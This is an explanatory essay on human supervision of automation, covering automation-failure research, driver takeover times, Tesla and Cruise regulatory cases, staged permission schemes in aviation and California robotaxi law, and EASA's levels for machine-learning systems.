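People who stop taking part in a task tend to lose track of it, and then respond slowly or wrongly when they have to take over again. Researchers call this being out of the loop. The previously mentioned 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether the problem grows with the degree of automation.

Each experiment had people do a task with at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions by how automated they were and by how well people did, then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is

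τ = (C − D) / P

where P is the number of pairs of conditions, C the number in which the more automated condition scored higher, and D the number in which it scored lower.

| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing) | 11 | −.29 |

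If there were no ties, .51 would mean that the more automated condition did better in about three pairs out of four. When the automation failed and people had to work by hand, those who had relied on more of it tended to do worse. Specialists call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Performance after a failure suffered most when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. For the air traffic controller, this happens when a tool that flags two aircraft on converging paths also selects which one to turn. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a failure. The suggested explanation is that choosing actions keeps a person aware of the situation, so a controller who still chooses the turns herself is better prepared to work without the tool.

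The boundary is somewhat uncertain because the researchers looked for it after seeing the main results, and only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure. Rank correlations also show the direction of an effect but not its size, so −.34 doesn't mean that people did 34% worse.

Even so, the results count against the simplest argument for intermediate autonomy, that moderate automation brings the benefits without the drawbacks. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. It recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure is a serious concern, and accepting somewhat worse routine performance.

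### The dispute over nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these results apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they found no such trade-off among licensed nuclear operators, whose awareness rose as automation increased.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed several older nuclear simulator studies. In one, at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did no measurable harm to performance after a failure. However, the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, and they could choose not to use the software. In another, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. Analysts searched the records for moments when a crew had fallen out of the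 loop and found 17 probable cases, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

A reply came from Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis. They raised five objections to the study of licensed operators:

- The failure was a valve that would not close. The software that guided the operators through their procedures kept working.
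- The awareness test asked which plant readings mattered, and operators could answer from general knowledge without knowing the current readings.
- The operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

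The objection about the valve is the most damaging, because the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. An operator whose software still works while a valve sticks is more like a driver whose lane-keeping still works when a tyre bursts, and extra automation might well help in that case. The objection about ratings is also hard to dismiss, since Jamieson and Skraaning had themselves labelled those ratings as support for the lumberjack model.

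The meta-analysis still includes few experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex real workplaces is an open question. There is fair evidence that when automation fails, novices perform worse if more of the task was automated, but too little evidence to say whether trained professionals do too. Most drivers have had little or no training in supervising a machine, so they are probably closer to the novices.

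### Where drivers look

Research gives little support for the idea that supervising a Level 2 car leaves the driver with more attention for spotting hazards. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 articles with 1,482 participants to compare Level 2 with manual driving. It found no overall difference in mental workload. With the system on, however, drivers looked at the road less and at the instrument panel and other places more. The difference was about half a standard deviation, which is conventionally a medium effect.

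Drivers also did more side tasks, such as using a phone, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect was large in three simulator samples but small and statistically insignificant in seven samples on real roads. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the results on side tasks and workload, but not in the results on where drivers looked.

Short tests may understate how much partial automation weakens drivers' supervision. In one of the reviewed simulator experiments, drivers with partial automation reacted as fast as manual drivers overall, but more slowly after 40 minutes. In another, run over three days, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time towards the end of each drive, but only when the automation was on.

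An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), found a larger change in workload. On average, drivers rated their workload at 43.5% of the maximum for manual driving and 22.7% with both steering and speed automated. These are drivers' own ratings, and the review included highly automated cars, in which people may have had little to supervise.

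De Winter and colleagues also found that automation could improve drivers' awareness of the road when they had instructions or a motive to look for objects, but that awareness fell below the level of manual driving when they did other tasks. So drivers can notice trouble in an automated car, but they can't be counted on to keep looking for it. Efforts to improve supervision should therefore focus on where drivers direct their attention.

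### Seconds to take over

Takeover time is the time from a request to intervene, or from a visible hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In that time the driver has to notice the request or hazard, understand the situation, choose a response and return their hands and feet to the controls.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h covers about 98 metres. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

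| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Long time available, compared with short | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without a side task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Request with sound or vibration, compared with a visual one alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

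The comparisons for closed eyes and for types of request rest on five or fewer studies each.

Some drivers took over slowly because they were in no hurry. The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in non-urgent ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest separating drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

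Average takeover times also don't show how slow the riskiest drivers are. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that individuals can take much longer than the mean, and that collisions happen among these outliers. Studies found a mean of roughly 3.6 seconds for drivers holding a device. If their takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and the standard deviation is assumed to be 1.8 seconds, about 18% of them would need more than five seconds and about one in 120 would need more than ten.

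By this estimate, the ten seconds that Regulation 157 allows would be enough for nearly everyone, including a driver absorbed in a film. One of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise also judged ten seconds adequate, and another considered anything under seven too short for a fully distracted driver. The regulation still needs its automatic stop for the one handover in 120 that takes longer, which would happen many times a day in a fleet that makes thousands of handovers daily.

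Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Someone in a simulator can't be hurt and probably expects something to happen within the hour. A commuter may go months without a request to take over, and could respond more slowly when one comes.

### Skill after the handover

Martens and Zhang note that the 129-study analysis covers how quickly drivers take over, not how well. By the usual measure, a driver who brakes after three seconds has taken over in time, even if she brakes so hard that the lorry behind hits her. Drivers need longer to drive well again than to touch the controls, but these studies can't show how much longer.

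Automation also takes over the routine work that gives people practice and leaves them the cases it can't handle, which are often the hardest. The Air France 447 copilots, for example, had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had not practised. A driver whose system works only on motorways still gets practice in town, but not at steering through fast traffic in the rain.

The evidence on skill is the thinnest of the four. Experiments on failures usually have people return to manual work after a period of automation, so they show how much skill people lose within a session but little about how much they lose over years. Practice seems to help, as the faster second takeovers suggest. But none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included automation failures in training, so its results may exaggerate the problem for people who rehearse failures. Airlines can require pilots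 to do so in a simulator, while car buyers rarely get comparable practice.

### Machines that don't know they need help

A system can alert its human supervisor only to problems it detects. In March 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration stepped up an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to watch the road throughout. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the agency was examining nine crashes in which the software did not quickly alert the driver in fog, glare or other poor conditions. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

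NHTSA (2026) reports that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The two failures can have the same cause, since the software may mistake glare that hides a car for an empty road.

According to the Associated Press, Tesla told the regulator that an updated version of the software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. If that is right, better detection can help, but Tesla did not claim the update would have prevented the other six.

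At Level 2, the driver is supposed to watch the road whether or not the system issues an alert. But a system that usually alerts the driver to problems can make the driver less watchful when it fails to. For example, a driver who has received alerts on previous foggy mornings may take the absence of one to mean that the cameras have a clear view.

The purchasing assistant has the same weakness. If it reliably asks the buyer about smudged invoices and missing product codes, she has no reason to look for the forged email it accepts.

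### Crash records

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, have studied whether cars with Level 2 systems crash less. IIHS (2024) reported little evidence that they do, and its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats".

In insurance claims, the safety benefit comes from collision warnings and emergency braking. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, according to CleanTechnica (2024). Adaptive cruise control and Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. Drivers don't have to supervise emergency braking, which acts only when they have probably failed to respond.

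*Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crash patterns for Nissans and for BMWs from 2013 to 2017. BMWs with the Level 2 system did not crash significantly less than those with lane departure prevention alone. Nissans with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on motorways and similar roads, but they also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely have used the system. The most likely explanation is that something else about these cars or their owners made them safer.

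These comparisons could miss a modest benefit because they count all cars that have the system, whether or not it was on. If drivers used it for a tenth of their mileage and it prevented half of the crashes in those miles, their total crashes would fall by only 5%. The cars are also old now, and newer systems may do better. Still, the figures don't support selling Level 2 as a safety feature, nor do they show that it makes driving more dangerous.

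### The Autopilot investigation and recall

The most detailed evidence about supervision comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which ran from August 2021 to April 2024. Investigators examined 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them into three categories, according to InsideEVs. One category was frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had time to respond. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to respond but did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard.

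Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in the simulator studies. Most people who were watching could have acted in that time, so the problem was these drivers' inattention. The crash files can't show how often supervision fails, because they leave out drivers who braked and avoided a crash.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined permissive automation with a weak system for keeping drivers engaged, creating a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable driver misuse apparently contributed. Calling the misuse foreseeable implies that the manufacturer should have designed for driver inattention.

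Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023 and changed their software remotely. According to Teslarati, the changes included additional checks when drivers switched on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, or used it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

NHTSA soon doubted that the recall remedy was enough. It opened a new inquiry on the day the original investigation closed, citing 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings started, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults*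 (2024).

Almost 99% of the vehicles (2,007,492) had received the remedy by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts only installations, and the inquiry into whether the remedy works still appears to be open. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further federal filings that list one of the two systems as engaged. The filings are heavily redacted, and a system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it.

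### Cameras, alerts and lock-outs

Carmakers try to keep a driver supervising mainly by monitoring her, warning her with increasing force when she stops paying attention, and withdrawing the feature if she ignores the warnings.

Driver monitoring works only if it measures attention. Many cars have used a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading her phone. According to InsideEVs, owners of older Teslas could also wedge an orange into the wheel to imitate a hand. A camera that follows the driver's eyes and head measures attention more directly, although a person can look at the road while thinking about something else. The system must also respond sensibly when something blocks the camera's view, which is why NHTSA's test with the covered camera was informative.

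Escalating alerts usually begin with a dashboard message, then add a sound or vibration. The takeover studies support this order, since people respond faster to sound and vibration than to a visual signal alone. But those studies tested requests to take over, not routine reminders, and a driver who hears several reminders on every trip might learn to silence them by tugging the wheel.

A lock-out gives the driver a reason to keep watching, because she loses the feature if she doesn't. It can last for the rest of the trip or longer. A related measure prevents the feature from starting on roads outside its operating domain, as US crash investigators recommended after the 2016 Florida crash.

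Most carmakers had not built these safeguards well by early 2024. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable, which was Teammate on the Lexus LS. The ratings assess design, so they don't show that Lexus drivers crash less.

Many of the Autopilot drivers had time to react, which is good reason to expect the safeguards to help, but there is still no direct evidence that they prevent crashes. The 20 crashes after the Tesla recall don't show whether the remedy reduced the risk. Measuring that would require the number of miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update, and a comparable group of cars without it. Tesla could have produced that evidence by sending the stricter alerts to a random half of the fleet a few months before the rest. Any carmaker that updates its software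 remotely could do the same.

### Skip the middle level, or engineer the supervision

Some developers have concluded that people can't supervise a machine that works well, and that companies should skip designs that rely on human supervision. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that Google employees testing a motorway feature some years earlier had napped and used their phones while the car was moving at speed. After those tests, the company gave up on features that need a human to take over. Mercedes also plans to go straight from Level 2 to Level 4, though mostly for commercial reasons.

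Skipping the middle levels avoids their worst problem, which is that the car drives well enough for its driver to stop paying attention but not well enough to be safe without that attention. But this approach is slow and expensive, and companies tend to start with small operating domains. It also still requires supervision during development, because prototypes need test drivers while engineers find out whether the car can drive safely without them. Test drivers face the same boredom, but an employer can train them, limit their shifts and watch them on camera.

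Designers can instead treat supervision as part of the machine and design it with the same care. Regulation 157 goes furthest toward this by requiring checks that the driver is available and an automatic stop. It still depends on the car detecting when the driver must take over, and it led to a product that few people bought. Strict monitoring also removes some of the convenience that buyers pay for, which may be why Tesla made part of its remedy optional.

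Engineering the supervision is more realistic for systems already on sale, because millions of people own Level 2 cars and won't stop using them. For new products, the choice should depend on what happens when the human does nothing. A lapse of attention does little harm if the machine can stop safely. Otherwise, the designer is relying on all four premises at once, including that the human will notice trouble, for which the evidence is poor.

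The purchasing assistant's orders can usually wait, so the buyer's attention is a harder problem than her reaction time. If 499 of every 500 orders are fine, she will probably approve the 500th without reading it. Her employer could test this by planting a few wrong orders in the queue, blocked from going through. If she catches 14 out of 20, her miss rate m is about 30%, and the company can lower the spending limit or send her fewer orders to check.

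## Staged permission: scope that widens with evidence

Staged permission means widening, holding or withdrawing a system's scope according to evidence from its operation. For example, a company that plants wrong orders in its buyer's queue can use the results to raise or lower its purchasing assistant's spending limit. The company might start the limit at $500, raise it to $5,000 after 1,000 orders without a serious mistake, and cut it again if errors become more common.

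Staged permission differs from a level because it can widen without any change to the machine. The software that places a $5,000 order can be identical to the software that had to stop at $500, and it can share the work with the buyer in the same way. The limit is higher because the company has seen more of what the software does.

### Landing in fog

To land in cloud or fog, an airliner follows radio beams towards the runway. If the pilots can't see the runway or its lights at a set decision height, they climb away, which is called a go-around. Instruments beside the runway also measure how far a pilot can see along it, and this distance must meet a minimum. Regulators sort these limits into categories, and the usual American ones are as follows.

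| Category | Lowest decision height | Lowest visibility |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 1,800 feet |
| II | 100 feet | 1,200 feet, or 1,000 feet with guidance all the way to touchdown |
| III, fail-passive system | 50 feet | 600 feet |
| III, fail-operational system | Usually none | 300 feet |

An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute is about 17 seconds from the runway at 200 feet and about four seconds from it at 50 feet. In four seconds a pilot can check that the aircraft is heading for the right spot, but could not fly the landing by eye.

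The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) distinguishes the two types of Category III landing system by what happens after a failure. A fail-passive system disconnects without disturbing the flight path, and the pilots normally have to go around. A fail-operational system can lose any single component and still finish the landing. One such design has three autopilots, so if one fails, the other two can still be checked against each other.

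Aircraft with fail-operational systems generally use an alert height, set at or below 200 feet, in place of a decision height. If a redundant part fails above the alert height, the crew goes around. If it fails below that height, the crew can continue, because the remaining parts can complete the landing. The pilots can touch down without seeing anything outside, and they need the 300 feet of visibility mainly to steer off the runway afterwards.

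The limit for a particular landing also depends on the crew's qualifications and the airport's equipment. If v is the lowest visibility that each one allows, then

v(landing) = max(v(aircraft), v(crew), v(airport))

A crew and aircraft approved for 300 feet must therefore wait for 600 feet at an airport that supports no less.

An airline that buys a capable aircraft must still have its crews make a required number of landings with the system on ordinary flights before it can use the lower limits. At least 90% must succeed, and an FAA inspector should watch at least a tenth of the required number. The FAA can then authorise lower limits and begin a validation phase, typically six months for a new operator, to see whether the airline's maintenance and procedures are good enough. Reaching the lowest Category III limits may take a second validation phase.

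A 90% success rate is acceptable here because an unsuccessful landing usually means that the system disconnected or performed badly while the pilots could still take over or go around. The airline runs its demonstration in conditions where such failures do little harm, and the results mostly test the airline itself. Counting landings could never show that dangerous failures are rare enough, so the manufacturer has to establish that separately, through engineering analysis and flight tests.

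### Two engines over an ocean

For decades, US rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a usable airport, measured at the speed the aircraft can fly on one engine. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the restriction to 1936, when operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show that their routes had landing fields at least every 100 miles. The 60-minute rule followed in 1953.

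Jet engines proved far more reliable, and airlines wanted to stop paying for a third or fourth. On one Atlantic route, a twin-engine Boeing 767 burned about 7,000 lb less fuel an hour than a three-engine Lockheed TriStar. In 1985, the FAA began approving twin-engine planes for extended operations, or ETOPS, on routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it raised the limit to 180 minutes.

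| Longest diversion | Most engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline originally needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | No ETOPS threshold | None |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 more months, flying 120-minute routes |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | Not offered at first; now mostly for named regions |

The shutdown rate is a 12-month average across all aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. That fleet must normally have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours, according to the copy of the US rule on CustomsMobile. At the strictest rate, 0.01, a twin-engine aircraft making eight-hour trips would have one shutdown in about 6,200 flights, according to Defense Daily.

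An airliner can fly on one engine, so the main danger is losing the second before it reaches an airport. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, F the length of the flight in hours and T the length of the diversion. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both engines is roughly

2Fr × rT = 2Fr²T

On an eight-hour flight, the chance is about 8 in 100 million at the 120-minute threshold and about 2 in 100 million at the 180-minute threshold. The risk falls by about three quarters even though the permitted diversion is 50% longer, because the formula squares the shutdown rate.

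This calculation is weakest in its assumption that engines fail independently. In 2001, a fuel leak emptied the tanks of an Air Transat A330 over the Atlantic. Both engines stopped, and the crew glided the plane to the Azores. A mechanic can also cause both engines to fail by making the same mistake on each, so US rules restrict when one mechanic can work on both engines of an ETOPS aircraft. Under the FAA's "preclude and protect" approach, airlines try to prevent diversions but must also plan for them, with enough fuel and an open airport.

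As engines improved, other hazards came to matter more. A cargo fire is equally urgent on an aircraft with four engines, and the suppression system works for only a limited time. One manufacturer's aircraft lost cabin pressure in cruise 73 times between 1980 and 2000, and 33 of those cases involved aircraft with more than two engines. The FAA therefore extended many ETOPS requirements to three- and four-engine passenger aircraft on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport. Experience with twin-engine aircraft had shown that the number of engines was too narrow a basis for the limit.

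Most later approvals also skipped the gradual progression through the stages. The FAA came to accept other evidence in place of an airline's own months of service with the aircraft, such as experience with a related engine and simulated ETOPS operations. This makes sense for engines, whose behaviour engineers understand well, but it means that the best-known example of staged permission worked partly by producing enough knowledge to make the stages unnecessary.

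### California's three permits

California applies a similar idea to automated cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began regulating tests with a driver in September 2014. Rules for driverless testing and public use took effect in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). In April 2026, the state replaced much of this regulation with rules that the DMV calls the most comprehensive in the country in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

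| Permit | Who supervises | What a maker of ordinary-sized driverless cars must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained employee at the wheel | Show insurance and train its drivers |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff | Test for 50,000 miles with a driver |
| Deployment | Remote staff | Test for 50,000 miles without a driver and submit a safety case |

Lorries need 500,000 miles at each testing stage, though most of these can come from other states. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The DMV can consult outside experts about the safety case, and approves an application if the maker's testing satisfies the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

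A company must do its test miles in the operational design domain where it wants to operate. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires new approval before a company adds a new area or type of road, changes its operating hours, raises its top speed by more than 15 mph, or removes a restriction such as one on bad weather. For an ordinary car, the company must also have tested for 25,000 miles in the enlarged domain. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* has a matching 25,000-mile rule for companies still at the driverless testing stage.

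The DMV can also narrow a permission without cancelling it, by reducing the fleet, the area or the hours, or by requiring the company to put a person back in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but can act at once if there is an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can request a hearing, but an immediate restriction stays in force while it waits. To regain its former scope, the company has to show how it has fixed the problem.

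### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had completed all three steps. Its 2021 deployment permit limited its driverless cars to parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and its rival Waymo sell driverless rides across the city at any hour. Just over a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

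On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. The maneuver was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, as a Level 4 car must. Pulling over is usually safer than staying in a traffic lane, but the software had misclassified the collision.

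The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It judged the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because the company had not disclosed the dragging when it first met officials. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers Cruise later hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not described the part officials might have missed. Cruise could still test with a driver, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first stage. Cruise never returned to driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

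The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October, 11 days after the crash. It suspended Cruise's permits 11 days after that, and Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers until then. A regulator that relies on a company for evidence is delayed whenever the company is not candid.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is λ per mile, and the crashes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

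e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied it to automated cars in 2016, when the US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

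That only rules out a rate worse than the human average. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since the relative error is roughly 1.96/√96 = 0.2. At the human rate, cars would drive nearly 9 billion miles before that many deaths occurred. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot establish before public release how safe an automated car is in terms of deaths and injuries.

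California's 50,000-mile requirement is tiny by comparison. Driving that far without a failure shows only that failures probably happen less than once every 17,000 miles, while human drivers in the US have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. The requirement can expose an obviously bad system but can't show that a good one is safer than a human driver, so most of the evidence for that has to come from the safety case.

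Staged permission gets around the problem by letting a company collect the remaining evidence in public service while the scope is still small. This exposes the public to some risk that no one has yet measured. The approach is easier to defend if each stage limits how much harm an undiscovered fault can do.

### Waymo's record

The DMV gave Waymo the state's first driverless testing permit in October 2018. Waymo's service later spread from parts of Phoenix and San Francisco to other cities, and in November 2025 it opened motorway trips to the public in three areas. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

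In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo employees published a peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the federal regulator, and human crashes from police records in the same counties. They counted crashes regardless of who caused them, left out motorways, adjusted the human rate for the busier streets that Waymo tends to use, and allowed for unreported injury crashes.

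Waymo's cars had two crashes involving a suspected serious or fatal injury, 85% fewer than the roughly 13 expected at the human rate. Because the count is so small, the 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from roughly 40% to 99%. Even so, a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have only about a one in 4,500 chance of having two or fewer such crashes. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven a total of 127 million miles, and the company estimated the reduction at about 90%.

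One objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, since the police records include drunk drivers and old cars without emergency braking. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly answered this by comparing Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with those for recent-model cars driven by humans. Waymo still had about 90% fewer injury claims. But Waymo employees co-wrote both studies, and Waymo chose where and when its cars drove. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has repeatedly pointed out that the mileage is too small to support conclusions about deaths.

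Koopman is right about deaths. If nobody had died in 127 million miles, the upper bound would be 3/127 million, or about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human figure. But at least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo car, including one in which a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles waiting in traffic. Two deaths change the 3 in the formula to 6.3, which raises the bound to about 5. Counting these crashes is harsh on Waymo, which doesn't appear to have caused either, but excluding crashes that others caused would require excluding them from the human figure too.

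Waymo was adding about 10 million miles a month in the summer of 2025, and its fleet has grown since, so it has probably passed 275 million miles. But with two deaths, it would need about 580 million miles to match the human figure at the same confidence. For now, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, but too little evidence to compare deaths.

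A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the Austin school district had recorded further cases after an earlier fix. These incidents would not appear in the injury figures unless a car hit a child.

### What the evidence has to assume

Widening a permission because of a good record makes sense only if future use will resemble past use. That assumption holds fairly well for engines, which behave much the same over Kansas as over the Atlantic. It also holds for automatic landing, because radio guidance works in fog as well as in clear air, though the pilots lose their view. It is less reliable in city traffic. When a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets in large numbers and the company suspended its service.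 Millions of miles driven past working lights had provided little evidence of how the cars would handle the outage. All the cars also ran the same software, so they failed together, which the rule of three does not account for. California's requirement for new miles in each new domain addresses planned changes, such as expansion to a new city, but not unexpected events where the cars already operate.

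The record must also include the failures. An engine shutdown is unmistakable, and many people learn of it. Cruise's crash was also obvious, but at first mainly the company, which stood to lose its permit, knew what the car did next. Any scheme that rewards a low number of reported failures gives companies a reason to report fewer. California's 2026 rules make regulators less dependent on companies' candor in two ways. They require data on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, which are more frequent than crashes and so harder to explain away as bad luck. They also let police officers file a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

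A track record is evidence about the system that produced it. ETOPS approvals apply to a particular airframe and engine combination, and an airline must repeat at least part of its landing demonstration when it adds a new aircraft type or new equipment. Robotaxi companies change their software many times a year, so Waymo's 127 million miles were driven using a series of versions. Most updates presumably make the cars safer, but one could introduce a fault that the earlier miles would not reveal. California requires new approval for a new vehicle model or a new area, but its list of changes that need approval doesn't include software updates. The purchasing assistant has the same problem if its supplier replaces the underlying model. The old model produced the 1,000 good orders, so the company should probably return to the $500 limit until it has checked some of the new model's orders.

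Finally, somebody must be able to withdraw the permission. The DMV could do this to Cruise in a day because one company controlled every car. Withdrawing a feature from cars that the public owns would be harder, although California now requires makers to tell buyers that its use depends on a valid permit. Withdrawal also becomes harder as the scope grows. When Cruise lost its permits, San Franciscans could still call a Waymo or a taxi. A regulator that wanted to ground a service providing hundreds of thousands of rides a week would face stranded passengers and a company with much more to lose, and might wait for stronger evidence than it would have needed at the start. The option to cut back the fleet, the hours or the area is therefore valuable, because officials are more likely to impose a small restriction early than a total ban late.

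## The European aviation regulator's levels for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the EU, assigns a machine-learning system a level based on how the system and its user divide decisions and actions. The level helps determine what evidence the developer must produce. Unlike SAE's driving levels, EASA's scheme includes systems that only advise. EASA explained the scheme in Issue 2 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024).

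| Level | EASA's name | What the AI does | Human's authority | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | A cockpit display that picks out nearby traffic |
| 1B | Human assistance | Helps the human choose | Full | An assistant that proposes where to divert |
| 2A | Cooperation | Acts under the human's direction | Full | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing |
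| 2B | Collaboration | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks flexibly | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, with a human who can step in after an alert | Limited | A drone fleet with one remote operator |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts alone | Not applicable | A fully autonomous flight |

EASA based the scheme on the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, so the air traffic controller's imaginary tool fits it well. A version that only flags pairs of aircraft on converging paths is Level 1A. The tool becomes Level 1B when it helps her choose what to do, for instance by listing three turns or making a single suggestion that she can accept or amend.

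Unlike a 1B tool, a 2A tool can act, for example by sending a turn instruction directly to the aircraft. At 2A, the division of tasks is fixed in advance, and the controller can check every decision and override every action. At 2B, the tool makes some decisions with relative independence, and tasks can move between it and the controller as traffic changes. At 3A, the controller can override the tool only when safety requires it, usually after an alert, and at 3B no human is involved.

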